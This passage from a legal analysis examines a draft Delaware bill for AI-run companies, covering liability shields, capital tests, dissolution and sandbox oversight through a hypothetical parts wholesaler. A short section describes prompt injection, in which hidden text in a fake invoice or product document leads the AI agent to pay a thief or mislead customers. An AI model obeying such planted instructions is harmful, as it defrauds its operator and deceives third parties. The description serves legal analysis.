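The presumptions could make an honest error look like fraud. If the AI agent told a shop that a fuel pump fit a truck when a table in its own files showed otherwise, the AIC would be presumed to know the right answer, and the agent would be presumed to have given the wrong one on purpose to get the shop to buy the pump. A human clerk who misread the same table would normally be careless at worst.

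Harbor Parts could try to use the agent's records to show that it had made a mistake. It is unclear whether a court would accept this evidence, because the draft's subsection on AI agents calls the knowledge "presumed" while an earlier subsection calls the same knowledge "deemed". Contrary evidence can usually overcome a presumption, but usually not a fact that the law "deems" true. Legislators could fix this by using the same word in both subsections.

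Courts can hold a company liable for its software's errors without such rules. *Principals* (D'Souza, 2026) describes how a man asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares in 2022. The chatbot told him he could claim the discount after he had traveled, contrary to the airline's policy. Air Canada in effect suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal made the airline pay. The passenger's claim rested on carelessness, so he did not need to show that the chatbot knew the truth. The draft's presumptions would matter most in claims that require more than carelessness.

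#### Manipulation

An outsider can also trick an AI agent, for example by hiding instructions in a document it reads, which is called prompt injection. A thief might send Harbor Parts a fake invoice containing a hidden notice that a supplier had changed banks. If the agent then paid the thief $60,000, the draft would presume that it intended the payment. Harbor Parts would still owe the real supplier, as a company generally does when a thief fools one of its employees.

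The presumption is harder to justify if the trick leads the agent to deceive someone else. A dishonest manufacturer might use hidden text to make the agent describe untested brake parts as certified. Harbor Parts would be a victim, but the draft would presume that its agent had intended to mislead the repair shops. A human salesperson who repeated the manufacturer's lie in good faith would not have committed fraud.

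A customer who tricked the agent into selling a $9,000 engine for $9 would probably not benefit, even though the customer could argue that the agent was presumed to intend the sale. Section 81-105 keeps ordinary principles of law and equity in force where they are consistent with the chapter, and those principles let courts cancel a contract that one side obtained by fraud.

#### Contracts and mistakes

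Contract law depends less on private intentions, because courts mostly look at what each side said and did, but knowledge still matters when one side makes a mistake. If a supplier mistakenly offered alternators at $19 each instead of $190, and the agent ordered 500, Harbor Parts would owe $9,500 instead of $95,000. A court may release a seller from the contract if the buyer knew about the error. The agent's purchase history would probably show that $19 was wrong, and the presumption would then help the supplier.

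Another common dispute is whether an agent had authority to sign. *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, from the lawyer's newsletter The Innovation Attorney, describes the usual rule. Actual authority comes from the company's own documents, while apparent authority comes from what the company communicates to the other side. If the AI agent ordered $80,000 of brake pads despite its $50,000 ceiling, it would lack actual authority, but a supplier unaware of the ceiling could probably still hold Harbor Parts to the order.

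The newsletter also claims that an AI agent's contract would bind an AIC only if a compliance system could prove that the agent had authority, but the draft contains no such condition. The draft treats outsiders as knowing whatever is in an AIC's public filings, but as knowing the operating agreement only if they have received it. A supplier would therefore be safer relying on an order that broke the private $50,000 ceiling than on an order for coffee, which is plainly outside the public statement of purpose. The draft does not settle whether Harbor Parts could refuse to pay for the coffee.

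#### Where the presumptions would apply

It is also unclear whether the presumptions apply in any lawsuit or only when a court applies Chapter 81 itself. Few of the chapter's own rules depend on what an AI agent knows. One that does is § 81-112, which lets someone who loses money by relying on an inaccurate filing recover only from a person who knew it was inaccurate. Most fraud law comes from past court decisions and other statutes, so on the narrow reading, the shop with the reconditioned calipers would again have to prove what the software knew. A court that applied another state's fraud law might also disregard Delaware's presumptions.

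### The company as the legal person

The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* describes legal personhood for "an entity that operates through an AI agent". This is more accurate than The Next Web's July report that Delaware wanted to give AI agents "a legal identity of their own". The *Fortune* essay that The Next Web drew on may have encouraged this reading, since Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote of giving "an autonomous system a recognizable legal identity".

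Under § 81-203 and § 81-204, the legal entity is the AIC, not its software, so Harbor Parts would keep its property, contracts and debts if Harbor Holdings replaced the AI agent. The draft counts an AI agent as a "person" only where that word refers to the manager, so that rules written for people can apply to the agent. Nothing in the draft lets the agent own property or bring a claim for itself. The operating agreement binds the agent, but only the AIC and the member may enforce it.

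The legal person that the Delaware draft would create is a company. By contrast, Rhee (2024), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, describes a future in which the law makes AI itself a legal person, able to serve as a director, officer or manager as humans and companies do today. The draft is therefore arguably compatible with laws in Idaho and Utah, which declare that AI is not a legal person, according to the *California Law Review* article *Legal Personhood of Potential People*.

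The AI agent would also have only partial control over the company's lawsuits. Under § 81-702 of the June draft, only the member may start or maintain an action in the AIC's name to enforce its rights, although Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote that an AIC could sue "at the agent's direction" and Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents could file lawsuits. If a repair shop refused to pay a $30,000 bill, the agent could send reminders and stop deliveries, but Harbor Holdings would have to decide whether to sue. The draft does not reserve the defense of lawsuits to the member, so if the company were sued, the agent could probably decide how to respond and instruct a lawyer.

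### Closing the company

Harbor Holdings could dissolve Harbor Parts at any time, and the operating agreement could set a date or event that would end the company. Under § 81-601, Harbor Parts would also dissolve if it had no member. For example, if Harbor Holdings went bankrupt because of an unrelated investment, it would automatically stop being the member, and Harbor Parts would have to close even if it was making money.

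A creditor, the Secretary of State or the attorney general could also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve the AIC for cause. The draft's examples of cause are:

- 30 continuous days without an AI agent
- too little capital
- business outside the statement of purpose
- unlawful activities

The court could choose a milder remedy, such as ordering Harbor Parts to stop selling a product. The official running the sandbox could order an AIC dissolved without going to court first.

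Dissolution begins a process called winding up, in which a company collects what it is owed, pays its debts and gives anything left to its owner. The draft makes the member responsible for this, not the AI agent. If there is no member, the draft allows the last member's legal representative to do it but does not require it. If no one does, an unpaid supplier might have to ask the Court of Chancery to appoint a receiver, which it can do for cause.

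#### Claims and deadlines

Harbor Parts could write to the creditors it knew about and set a deadline for claims, at least 120 days after they received the letter. It would owe nothing to a creditor who missed the deadline. If it rejected a claim that arrived on time, the creditor would have 90 days to sue. These short deadlines would not apply to claims that were still uncertain when the company dissolved, or to claims from later events, such as an accident caused by a part it had already sold.

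For those claims and for unknown creditors, Harbor Parts could publish a notice at least once in a newspaper that circulates in Delaware. Anyone who did not sue within three years of publication would lose their claim. A repair shop in Ohio would be unlikely to see the notice. The company could also ask the Court of Chancery to decide how much money to set aside for future claims, and the court could appoint someone to represent claimants not yet identified. Once Harbor Parts had set that money aside, those claimants could not pursue its other assets.

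If Harbor Parts had $400,000 when it dissolved and paid $260,000 to its creditors, Harbor Holdings would receive the remaining $140,000. If a Harbor Parts jack injured a mechanic two years later and the mechanic won a $200,000 judgment, § 81-604 would let the mechanic recover from Harbor Holdings up to the $140,000 it received after the dissolution. The mechanic could not use § 81-604 to recover profits that Harbor Parts had paid out in earlier years, and the claim would fail if the mechanic sued after the three-year deadline.

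The sandbox rules require participants to keep their records for only two years after they leave the program. Harbor Parts' owner could delete the AI agent's records while people still had time to sue, unless the owner already had a duty to preserve them for a lawsuit.

The act might also expire before the claims period ends. If Harbor Parts opened six months after the act became law and dissolved after a 24-month test, the act would have only six months left, while some claimants would still have three years to sue. The draft has no transition rule for those claims, or for an AIC that is still winding up when the act expires.

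## Who would pay for harm the company causes

Anyone harmed by an AIC could sue it, and it would owe damages like any other company. Comer's objection matters most when the AIC cannot pay. The draft bill would usually protect the member in that case, with several exceptions. But the bill also imposes a funding duty that, read literally, would make the member cover almost the whole loss.

Suppose Harbor Parts, the hypothetical truck-parts wholesaler, buys brake parts from a supplier that its AI agent failed to check. The parts fail, and a court orders Harbor Parts to pay $5 million to injured drivers. The sandbox would let Harbor Parts trade only with other entities, but its products could still injure individuals. Like the cyclist in the grocery example, the drivers had no chance to ask the owner, Harbor Holdings, for a guarantee.

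### The general shield

Section 81-303(a) of the draft written for the Delaware General Assembly makes an AIC's debts "solely" its own. Being the member or acting as one does not by itself make the member liable for those debts, even after the AIC dissolves.

The D&O Diary describes the member's protection under the draft as the same kind of limited liability that owners of a traditional company have. The basic rule is close to section 18-303 of Delaware's LLC Act. That section also protects an LLC's managers, but the draft protects only the member, since an AI agent has no property to lose.

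Replacing the human manager also removes a possible defendant. An LLC's limited liability does not protect managers from claims over their own carelessness, so people hurt by an ordinary company can sometimes sue the manager who made the mistake. If the AI agent made every decision at Harbor Parts, there might be no human manager to sue.

Under § 81-303(b), a failure to follow company formalities would not by itself make the member liable. The Innovation Attorney states that the member keeps this liability shield only if the AIC logs its agent's activity and tells counterparties that it is a supervised test. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that the shield exists "only for participants that follow the rules". The draft imposes such duties, but § 81-303 does not make the shield depend on them. If Harbor Parts kept poor records, the state could shut it down, but Harbor Holdings would not automatically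 owe its debts.

### Treating the company as its owner's tool

When a company cannot pay, its creditors may argue that it was never really separate from its owner. In *Manichaean Capital v. Exela Technologies* (2021), the Court of Chancery listed the main questions for a judge who is considering whether to pierce the veil:

- Did the company have enough capital for its business?
- Was it solvent?
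- Did it observe formalities?
- Did the owner siphon off its money?
- Was it a facade for the owner?

Creditors also have to show fraud or a similar injustice. The same court held in *Wallace v. Wood* (1999) that the company must in effect be a sham that exists only as a vehicle for fraud.

Courts apply much the same test to LLCs but give less weight to formalities. In *NetJets Aviation v. LHC Communications* (2008), a federal appeals court in New York applied Delaware law to an LLC that owed money to a private-jet company. It let the jet company take its claim against the LLC's sole owner to trial, partly because of evidence that he had moved money in and out of the LLC as he pleased.

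Creditors could also argue that the company acted as the owner's agent in the legal sense. They would not need to prove fraud, but they would have to show that the owner controlled the company's actions much more closely than owners normally do. The drivers might well try this argument, because Harbor Holdings would choose the AI agent and could retrain it and limit its spending.

Section 81-303(c) of the draft would block the claim if Harbor Parts was adequately capitalized when it bought and sold the parts. In that case, it would also block a claim that the member is liable solely because the AIC was its "instrumentality", or tool. Adequate capital would be a complete defense to both claims, whereas in an ordinary veil-piercing case it is one consideration among several.

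The protection from agency claims is probably the more valuable part, since Delaware courts already rarely pierce the corporate veil just because a company is its owner's tool. Creditors must also show fraud or injustice.

Harbor Holdings would lose this defense if Harbor Parts was not adequately capitalized, but the drivers would still have to prove that it controlled Harbor Parts closely enough to be liable. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that the owner loses its protection more automatically, if it does not give the AIC enough capital. The clause does not have that effect, although the owner's separate duty to fund the AIC might.

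### The five-part capital test

The draft defines "adequately capitalized" in § 81-102. Before the accident, Harbor Parts has $100,000 in debts and $250,000 in assets, including $120,000 in cash. The Secretary of State has set the minimum capital amount at $100,000.

| Requirement | Before the accident | After the $5 million judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Able to continue as a going concern | Assume yes | Almost certainly not |
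| Enough capital for its business | Assume yes | No |
| Able to pay debts as they come due | Assume yes | No |
| Assets greater than debts plus the minimum | Yes: $250,000 against $200,000 | No: $250,000 against $5.2 million |
| Cash at least equal to the minimum | Yes: $120,000 against $100,000 | Yes, until it starts to pay |

Harbor Parts therefore passes the test before the accident. Section 81-303(c) applies the test at the time of the AIC's act or omission, so the later judgment would not remove the member's defense. If the shield holds, the drivers and the existing creditors share $250,000 against debts of $5.1 million, or about 5 cents on the dollar. The drivers receive about $245,000 and bear the remaining $4.75 million of their losses. These figures assume that all creditors have equal priority and exclude legal costs and taxes.

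The result could change if the agent caused harm over several weeks. Harbor Parts passes the test by only $50,000, so if a first batch of brake parts led to $80,000 in claims, its assets would no longer exceed its debts plus the minimum. Harbor Holdings would then lose the defense for any later batch the agent sold, unless it had first added money.

#### Room for dispute

Only the last two requirements compare fixed amounts. The drivers could argue that $250,000 was never "sufficient capital" for a company selling brake parts, since one bad batch can injure many people. A court might look at how much capital and insurance similar wholesalers carry. If the court agreed with the drivers, Harbor Holdings would lose the defense even though the brake-parts company had met the state's minimum.

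The draft does not specify who would have to prove that an AIC was adequately capitalized. Giving that burden to the member would make sense, because the member has access to the AIC's accounts and an injured driver does not.

It is also unclear how to count a claim that has not yet reached judgment. The test includes contingent liabilities, which are debts that depend on a future event, such as losing a lawsuit. If Harbor Parts had a 20% chance of losing a $5 million case, a court might count the claim as $1 million, count it in full, or leave it out until a loss became likely. The company would fail the test under the first two methods and might pass under the third.

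### When the member would have to pay

Section 81-303(d) makes the member liable in some cases even if the AIC has enough capital.

#### Fraud and willful violations

The member is liable if it "used the AIC to engage in fraud or any willful violation of law". The draft defines a willful violation more broadly than the everyday sense of a deliberate one. Its definition also covers someone who "should have known" that the law prohibited that kind of conduct, which is closer to carelessness.

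If Harbor Holdings instructed the agent to ship truck batteries without legally required hazard labels, it could not escape liability by proving that it had never heard of the rule, because a parts wholesaler should know that such rules exist.

The exception is less useful if the AI agent breaks the law on its own initiative. The draft would presume that the agent and the AIC had the necessary knowledge and intent, but not that the member did. Harbor Holdings could reply that it had not "used" the company to break the law. The drivers might argue that an owner uses a company by putting it to work and taking the profits, but a court would probably want some sign that the owner had directed, encouraged or at least tolerated the conduct.

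This leaves a gap in the cases that seem to worry Comer most, where no human chose to do anything wrong. Legislators could close it by making the member liable for the AI agent's serious violations, even if the member didn't know about them, but that would also remove much of the reason to form an AIC.

#### Business outside the stated purpose

The member is also liable if it "caused or allowed" the AIC to do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the statement of purpose. An LLC's owner does not normally owe the company's debts just because the company entered a new line of business.

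For example, the agent might start renting out trucks, although Harbor Parts' statement of purpose covers only the sale of parts. Harbor Holdings would probably be liable for an injury caused by a rented truck if rental income had appeared in the monthly accounts and it had done nothing. It would have a better defense if the agent had rented out only one truck, the night before the injury.

Section 81-705 lets the owner see any record the AIC keeps, so a creditor could argue that the owner should have known about anything in the AI agent's records. The Innovation Attorney says the activity log could become the evidence that defeats the owner's liability shield. The owner might reply that there were too many records to read, but it could have used software to search them for rentals.

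The draft also leaves the size of the member's liability unclear. If Harbor Holdings used the company to cheat one repair shop out of $40,000, it should clearly owe the shop that money. Section 81-303(d) provides only that "the member is liable", so the injured drivers might claim that Harbor Holdings owed them $5 million as well. A court would probably limit the liability to harm from the fraud, but a few more words in the bill could make that limit explicit.

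#### The member's own conduct

Section 81-302(c) preserves liability under other laws for what the member itself does. This may be the drivers' best way to recover money from Harbor Holdings, because they would not need to pierce the veil or prove fraud. They could argue that Harbor Holdings was careless when it chose the AI agent, trained it to buy the cheapest parts or ignored warnings about the supplier.

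Owners of ordinary companies face similar claims. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a parent corporation could be directly liable for pollution at its subsidiary's plant if the parent had run the plant itself, but not merely because it owned the subsidiary.

The drivers would still have to show that Harbor Holdings owed them a duty of care. Courts would decide that under tort law, which covers injuries and other civil wrongs, usually applying the rules of the state where the accident happened. Courts have rarely had to decide how closely the owner of an AI-run company must supervise it.

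An owner might respond by staying out of the business to avoid doing anything it could be sued for. That would be risky because the draft also makes the owner liable for unauthorized business that it "allowed". The owner would still have to watch the company's finances, because it must add money when they fall short.

### The duty to add money

Section 81-402(b) requires the member to make further contributions "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and the draft sets no limit on the amount. Under § 81-403, the member owes that money to the AIC, and any creditor may enforce the duty on the AIC's behalf.

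After the judgment, Harbor Parts owes $5.1 million. It has $250,000 in assets, but to pass the capital test again it needs more than $5.2 million, enough to cover its debts plus the $100,000 minimum. Read literally, the draft would require Harbor Holdings to contribute just over $4.95 million, and the drivers could sue to make it do so. Harbor Parts could then pay everyone in full.

Section 81-303(a) supports the opposite conclusion. Under it, being the member does not by itself make the member personally liable for the AIC's debts, "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise". Harbor Holdings would argue that a duty to contribute $4.95 million to pay the drivers is an indirect liability that this clause rules out.

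The drivers could reply that they were enforcing a debt Harbor Holdings owed the company, not holding Harbor Holdings liable for what the company owed them. That distinction is legally defensible, but Harbor Holdings would lose the same amount either way.

The clash may come from borrowed wording. A national model statute for LLCs has almost the same phrase about contribution but no open-ended duty to keep a company funded. The drafters of the Delaware proposal may have added that duty without adjusting the liability shield.

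#### Which reading is more likely

A judge would probably try to avoid the literal reading. If the member always had to cover the AIC's losses, there would be little reason to list fraud and other special cases in which the member was liable. Spotlight Delaware reported Zeberkiewicz's view that companies would enter the sandbox to test an autonomous entity with a liability shield. A wealthy owner would gain little from a shield that disappeared whenever the AIC suffered a large loss.

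Narrower readings also have problems. A court could limit the duty to restoring the $100,000 minimum, but the capital test counts all of the AIC's debts. Or it could decide that the duty applies only while the company is operating. Harbor Holdings could then dissolve Harbor Parts after the accident and refuse to add any capital. The drivers could argue that the duty arose as soon as the company became liable to them.

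The operating agreement probably could not remove the duty. It can govern many of the member's obligations, but § 81-205 does not let it restrict the rights that the chapter gives to outsiders, including a creditor's right to enforce contributions.

This analysis rests on the draft's wording, since no court has ruled on it. According to Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, the law professor Ann Lipton has also questioned whether the AIC would provide the protection its drafters intend. Legislators could remove the doubt by deciding whether the duty to add money applies after a large loss and, if so, whether to cap it.

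### Comparison with an ordinary LLC

The draft is stricter about funding than Delaware's LLC law, which lets a person join an LLC without contributing anything. A founder can therefore start an LLC with no money. Under the draft, Harbor Holdings would have to give Harbor Parts enough cash or easily sold securities to pass the capital test from the beginning.

An LLC's owners, called members, generally have to contribute only what they promised. Section 18-502 of the LLC Act, reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 18-502*, lets the company demand cash if a member fails to provide promised property or services. A creditor can sometimes enforce the promise too, but generally only if they relied on it when extending credit.

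The Court of Chancery considered such a claim in its opinion in *Hassanein v. NTO Fund I*, posted on the Delaware Courts site. A man had lent money to a company that was supposed to repay him from a co-founder's contribution. When the co-founder did not contribute and the company did not repay him, he sued both.

A driver hit by a truck has not extended credit or relied on anyone's promise, so this rule would not normally help the driver. The draft's version would be much broader because the duty comes from the statute and any creditor can enforce it.

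The draft also limits payments to owners more tightly than the rules for LLCs do. Before the accident, Harbor Parts could pay Harbor Holdings at most $20,000 in cash, because it has to keep $100,000. An LLC with the same accounts could usually pay out all $120,000 of its cash, since its remaining $130,000 in assets would still cover its debts.

If the AI agent paid out $100,000 by mistake, § 81-408 would make Harbor Holdings return the excess only if it knew the payment broke the rule. The duty to add money would partly solve this problem. Harbor Parts would have $20,000 in cash left, so its owner would have to contribute $80,000 whether or not it had noticed the mistake.

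The draft is looser than LLC law mainly because adequate capital would protect an AIC's owner completely from agency claims. An LLC's owner has no such guarantee, however much money the company holds. Injured people could probably recover more from an AIC than from an empty LLC, but the AIC's owner could be safer from liability than the owner of an equally well-funded LLC.

### An owner with little money

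Even if a member's duty to contribute is unlimited, creditors can collect only what the member can pay. The member of every AIC in the sandbox would be an entity, which might own little besides the AIC. If Harbor Holdings had $300,000 and no debts of its own, a court could order it to pay $4.95 million, but the drivers and other creditors would have only $550,000 to share.

Harbor Holdings' own limited liability would protect the individuals or investors behind it in the ordinary way. To reach them, the drivers would need to pierce a second veil under Delaware's usual rules, and the draft's special exceptions would not apply.

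Applicants would have to prove that they were adequately capitalized when they applied, but Chapter 81 would not require a member to keep enough money to support its AIC. Harbor Holdings could pass the initial check and later pay its spare cash to its owners. Other laws let creditors recover some payments that leave a company insolvent, but the creditors would have to file another lawsuit.

A sale of the AIC could cause a similar problem. Under § 81-502, a new member becomes liable for the old member's obligations. The draft does not specify whether the old member remains liable too. If not, a rich owner could try to transfer a troubled AIC to a poor owner. State officials might block such a sale during the sandbox, since they would have approved a particular company as the owner.

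#### Insurance and legal costs

The draft allows an AIC to buy insurance but does not require it. The Sandbox Committee could make insurance a condition of approval, because § 8006 lets it attach conditions. A requirement in the bill would give injured people more certainty.

The following outcomes use the same accounts as before. The insurance example assumes a policy that pays $2 million to the drivers.

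| Situation | Drivers receive | Harbor Holdings adds |
|---|---|---|
| The shield holds and there is no insurance | About $245,000 | Nothing |
| The shield holds and the policy pays $2 million | About $2.24 million | Nothing |
| The member must add money but has only $300,000 | About $539,000 | $300,000 |
| The member must add money and can pay in full | $5 million | Just over $4.95 million |

An insurer might be reluctant to offer that policy. PropertyCasualty360's *AI risks and D&O insurance* (2026) reports that insurers are responding to AI risks with exclusions, higher premiums and demands for information about how companies govern AI. The article is about insurance for directors and officers, who may have to pay personally for decisions they make at work. An AIC would need other policies for brake failures, but the insurers selling them would also have to estimate how often an AI agent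 makes expensive mistakes.

Harbor Holdings' legal bills could reduce what the drivers receive. Section 81-704 generally requires an AIC to reimburse its member for the costs of lawsuits the member faces because of that role, and allows the AIC to pay legal fees in advance. If Harbor Parts paid $100,000 toward Harbor Holdings' defense before the judgment, the creditors would have $150,000 left to share, or about 3 cents on the dollar instead of 5. They could argue that the payment was a prohibited distribution, since the company no longer had enough capital. Paying the lawyers directly might avoid that objection.

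The reimbursement rule excludes claims arising from a breach of the member's fiduciary duties or from an improper distribution, but it does not mention fraud. A member that had to pay for its own fraud might therefore ask the AIC to reimburse it. A court would probably refuse, but the draft should exclude such claims explicitly.

### Civil damages in the sandbox rules

The drivers might also use a clause in Chapter 80, which sets up the sandbox. Under § 8003(d), a company admitted to the program (the AIC's member) "is not immune from civil damages for acts or omissions under this chapter". Because § 81-101 makes Chapter 81 subject to the sandbox rules, the drivers could argue that § 8003(d) overrides the shield.

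A narrower reading is more convincing. "This chapter" means Chapter 80, so the clause probably covers a company's own conduct as a sandbox participant, such as failing to make a required disclosure. It also makes clear that a waiver of a licensing rule does not give immunity from lawsuits.

Section 8008 supports this reading because it requires each AIC to notify its counterparties that the AIC and its owner have Chapter 81's liability shields. That notice would be misleading if § 8003(d) removed the shields. Injured drivers would not receive it because they are not counterparties.

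The drivers might also lose the chance of a jury trial in Delaware. The draft gives the Court of Chancery exclusive jurisdiction over disputes arising "in connection with" a transaction that involves the tested business. Harbor Parts' sale of brake parts to a repair shop is such a transaction, but it is unclear whether someone else's later injury claim would be connected with it. Legislators could limit the clause to disputes between the AIC and the companies it deals with.

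### The developer of the AI agent

Harbor Holdings would probably buy its AI agent from an outside developer. The draft's shield would not protect the developer, because § 81-303 covers only the member. But the draft creates no new claim against the developer, and its presumptions about knowledge and intent apply only to the agent and the AIC.

The drivers would therefore rely mostly on ordinary tort law. Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, argues that negligence, the law of carelessness, should be the main basis for governing AI through lawsuits. He says its flexibility suits general-purpose AI models and the complicated ways companies develop and release them. Other scholars have generally preferred different legal rules.

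To win, the drivers would need to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure helped cause the accident. The developer might blame Harbor Holdings' instructions or choice of supplier, while Harbor Holdings might blame the model. The drivers could sue both, but they would need evidence about the software that both companies might want to withhold.

Since January 1, 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred AI companies from defending themselves by arguing that the AI system, not the company, caused the harm, according to Baker Botts' *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*. Claimants still have to prove the rest of their case. A House Democrat has also proposed a draft federal bill that would make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

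A developer could set up a Delaware subsidiary to own an AIC. The liability shield would then protect the subsidiary, but the developer could still be sued over its own work on the agent.

### Courts in other states

Delaware's rules would help owners less if courts elsewhere refused to apply them, but those courts usually apply them to existing Delaware companies. In *Leaser v. Prime Ascot* (2025), for example, a federal court in California applied Delaware law to decide whether to pierce the veil of several Delaware companies, which means holding owners liable for a company's debts, according to the National Law Review.

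An owner can lose even when a court applies Delaware law. In 2012 Pileggi, who writes a blog on Delaware business cases, reported that a federal court in New York had pierced the veil of a Delaware LLC.

The Innovation Attorney notes that scholars have begun to ask whether courts outside Delaware would honor an AIC's liability shield when their own residents were harmed. Existing rules developed for companies in which people made the decisions. An Ohio judge might follow Delaware law because the AIC is a Delaware company, or might find that the shield conflicts with Ohio's public policy.

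### Is the shield too generous?

Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that the shield seemed too generous and not well enough justified, TechSpot reported. Jenkins asked why anyone would create a legal entity to "protect the owners of Skynet from liability". Skynet is the AI that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films.

A common justification for limited liability is that it encourages people to invest in companies they do not control. Small shareholders would be reluctant to buy stock if they could lose their house because of a manager's mistake. Harbor Holdings is in a different position, because it owns the whole company, chooses the AI agent and can replace it. But Delaware already gives limited liability to the sole owner of an LLC, even if that owner runs the business personally. Baker's criticism therefore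 applies most strongly to the extra protection from agency claims. The drafters have not publicly explained why an owner of an AI-run company needs that protection.

Supporters reply that the AIC would make it easier to find someone to hold responsible. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a legal identity creates a "defined target" for damages and that the draft ties capital to liability. Callahan told the sandbox subcommittee in June that nobody is clearly accountable when today's AI agents cause problems, Spotlight Delaware reported.

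Whether the AIC would help the drivers depends on who would otherwise run the agent. It would help if the alternative were an anonymous operator or an LLC with no money, because the drivers would know whom to sue and the company would have at least some cash. But a person or large company that ran the agent directly would owe the full $5 million, and forming an AIC instead could leave the drivers with a small fraction of that.

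The shield also affects how careful owners are. Teachout argues in The Capitol Forum that the threat of liability deters companies from building dangerous products, partly because investors avoid businesses that could face large claims. Before the accident, Harbor Parts' assets exceed its debts by $150,000. If that is all its owner, Harbor Holdings, can lose, a $50 million accident costs the owner no more than a $5 million one, so the owner has less reason to pay for a safety check that would prevent the larger accident.

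Arbel and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about AI-run companies in general. They describe an "A-corp" that humans own and AIs run, and argue that it would respond rationally to liability because the AIs would need its resources to achieve their goals. Delaware's draft does not give the AI agent a comparable stake. The member owns the business, can take out profits and can replace the agent at any time, so the incentive to be careful would depend mainly on how much the member could lose.

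## How the state would admit, supervise and stop these companies

If an AIC's owner could lose only a limited sum, the threat of lawsuits would not always prevent carelessness, and more would depend on how well officials chose and supervised these companies. Chapter 80 of the draft for the Delaware General Assembly gives that work to the Sandbox Committee and the Sandbox Administrator, who is the Secretary of State or a designee.

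### Applying

Harbor Holdings, the hypothetical owner of the truck-parts wholesaler, could apply because it is a Delaware LLC. Corporations, limited partnerships and statutory trusts formed in Delaware could apply too. Applicants would have to give details of their record and finances, and describe what they wanted to test and how the public would benefit. They would also have to describe the risks to counterparties and, separately, the risks to everyone else.

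The test plan would give estimated dates for entering and leaving the market and for obtaining any license the business would eventually need. The wind-down plan would cover what happens if the test ends on schedule, if Harbor Holdings abandons it early or if the state stops it. If Harbor Parts had taken payment for 400 sets of brake pads when officials closed it, the plan might name another wholesaler to ship them.

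An officer of Harbor Holdings would also swear that the company "has the technical and operational ability to terminate" its AI agent, but the draft does not require a demonstration. Shutting down the program might not be enough, because the agent could have scheduled payments or placed standing orders in other companies' systems. If an outside developer ran the agent on its own servers, Harbor Holdings would need the developer's help, or at least a way to cut off the agent's access to the bank account. The committee could ask for a rehearsal of the shutdown as a condition of approval.

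### Review and exemptions

The Sandbox Administrator would have 10 business days to check the application, request anything missing, consult the state agencies concerned and recommend a decision. The committee would have to decide within 30 calendar days of the filing. It could extend the deadline once by up to 30 days on its own, or agree with the applicant on an extension of up to 60 days. The draft does not specify what happens if the committee misses the deadline.

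The committee would have to judge whether Harbor Holdings understood its innovation and had a good enough plan to test, monitor and end it "while ensuring that a counterparty is protected from a test's failure". That standard doesn't cover the public, so the committee could approve the test without finding that drivers were safe, although Harbor Holdings would have to describe the danger that faulty brakes pose to them. The committee could also refuse or attach conditions, since the draft doesn't oblige it to admit anyone.

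The committee would then decide which rules to waive. For each one, the Administrator would have to ask the agency that enforces it for approval, and a refusal would bind the committee. An agency that did not answer in time would probably also block the waiver, because the draft binds the committee when an agency "does not approve" a waiver.

Allan Kyle, a member of Delaware's AI committee, told Spotlight Delaware that he could not foresee which regulations applicants would want waived, and Callahan, who chairs the sandbox subcommittee, said the same. One possibility is a Delaware law that took effect on April 23, 2026. It bars nonhuman entities, including AI agents, from holding licenses as nurses or physicians, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A company that wanted an AI agent to practice medicine could request a waiver, but the licensing authorities could refuse,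 and would have good reason to, because legislators settled the question so recently.

The veto does not cover statutes that no agency enforces, such as Delaware's rules on the sale of goods, which buyers and sellers enforce in court. If Harbor Holdings asked the committee to waive the implied promise that goods are fit for ordinary use, no agency could object. The attorney general might argue that the promise is a consumer protection law, which the committee cannot waive, but the buyers would be businesses, not consumers.

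A more basic problem is that the draft exempts the "eligible sandbox applicant", which is Harbor Holdings, but Harbor Parts would do the buying and selling. Officials would presumably treat a waiver as covering both companies, since it would otherwise be useless, but a court hearing a customer's lawsuit might read the text more strictly.

### The ten voting seats

| Seat | Who fills it |
|---|---|
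| Secretary of State, who chairs | The governor appoints the secretary, with the state Senate's consent |
| Attorney general | Voters elect the attorney general |
| Chief Justice of the Delaware Supreme Court | The governor appoints the Chief Justice for 12 years, with the Senate's consent |
| Chair of the Delaware AI Commission | Currently Griffith, a state representative |
| Two Delaware lawyers | The governor |
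| Two people with experience in developing or implementing AI | The governor |
| Two others, with no stated qualifications | The Secretary of State |

The governor would choose four of the committee's members. The Secretary of State, whom the governor appoints, would hold one seat and choose two more members, so the two officials would fill seven of the ten seats. Their six appointees would serve at their pleasure, so either official could remove an appointee who voted against that official's wishes.

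A decision needs six votes however many members attend, so the seven could admit a company even if the attorney general, the Chief Justice and the AI Commission's chair all objected. The seven might well disagree among themselves, and lawyers with reputations to protect do not always vote as a governor would like. But the draft gives the more independent members no way to block an application, and it reserves no seat for representatives of consumers, workers or small businesses.

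Four legislators, two from each chamber, would attend without a vote. The majority's leaders would pick all four, including the two from the minority party.

#### The Chief Justice's seat

The Court of Chancery would hear disputes over an AIC's transactions, and appeals go to the Delaware Supreme Court. The Chief Justice might therefore see Harbor Parts' confidential application, vote to admit the company, and later receive an appeal from a repair shop that says the company cheated it.

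Judges normally step aside when people could reasonably question their impartiality, and the other four justices could hear the appeal. That would work for one case, but it would be more awkward if AICs became common and the state's most senior judge repeatedly had to withdraw from cases about a new area of company law.

The draft lets the Chief Justice send a designee, but this only partly separates the two roles. The designee could share the committee's confidential records with the Chief Justice and would vote in the Chief Justice's place.

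Judges sometimes serve on bodies outside the courts. In *Mistretta v. United States* (1989), the US Supreme Court allowed federal judges to sit on the commission that writes sentencing guidelines. But writing those guidelines is closer to a judge's ordinary work than deciding which businesses may open, and the ruling does not settle what Delaware's constitution permits. Legislators could keep judicial expertise on the committee by giving the seat to a retired judge.

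### What a business customer would learn

Before dealing with a repair shop, Harbor Parts would have to disclose:

- its owner's name, contact details and registration number
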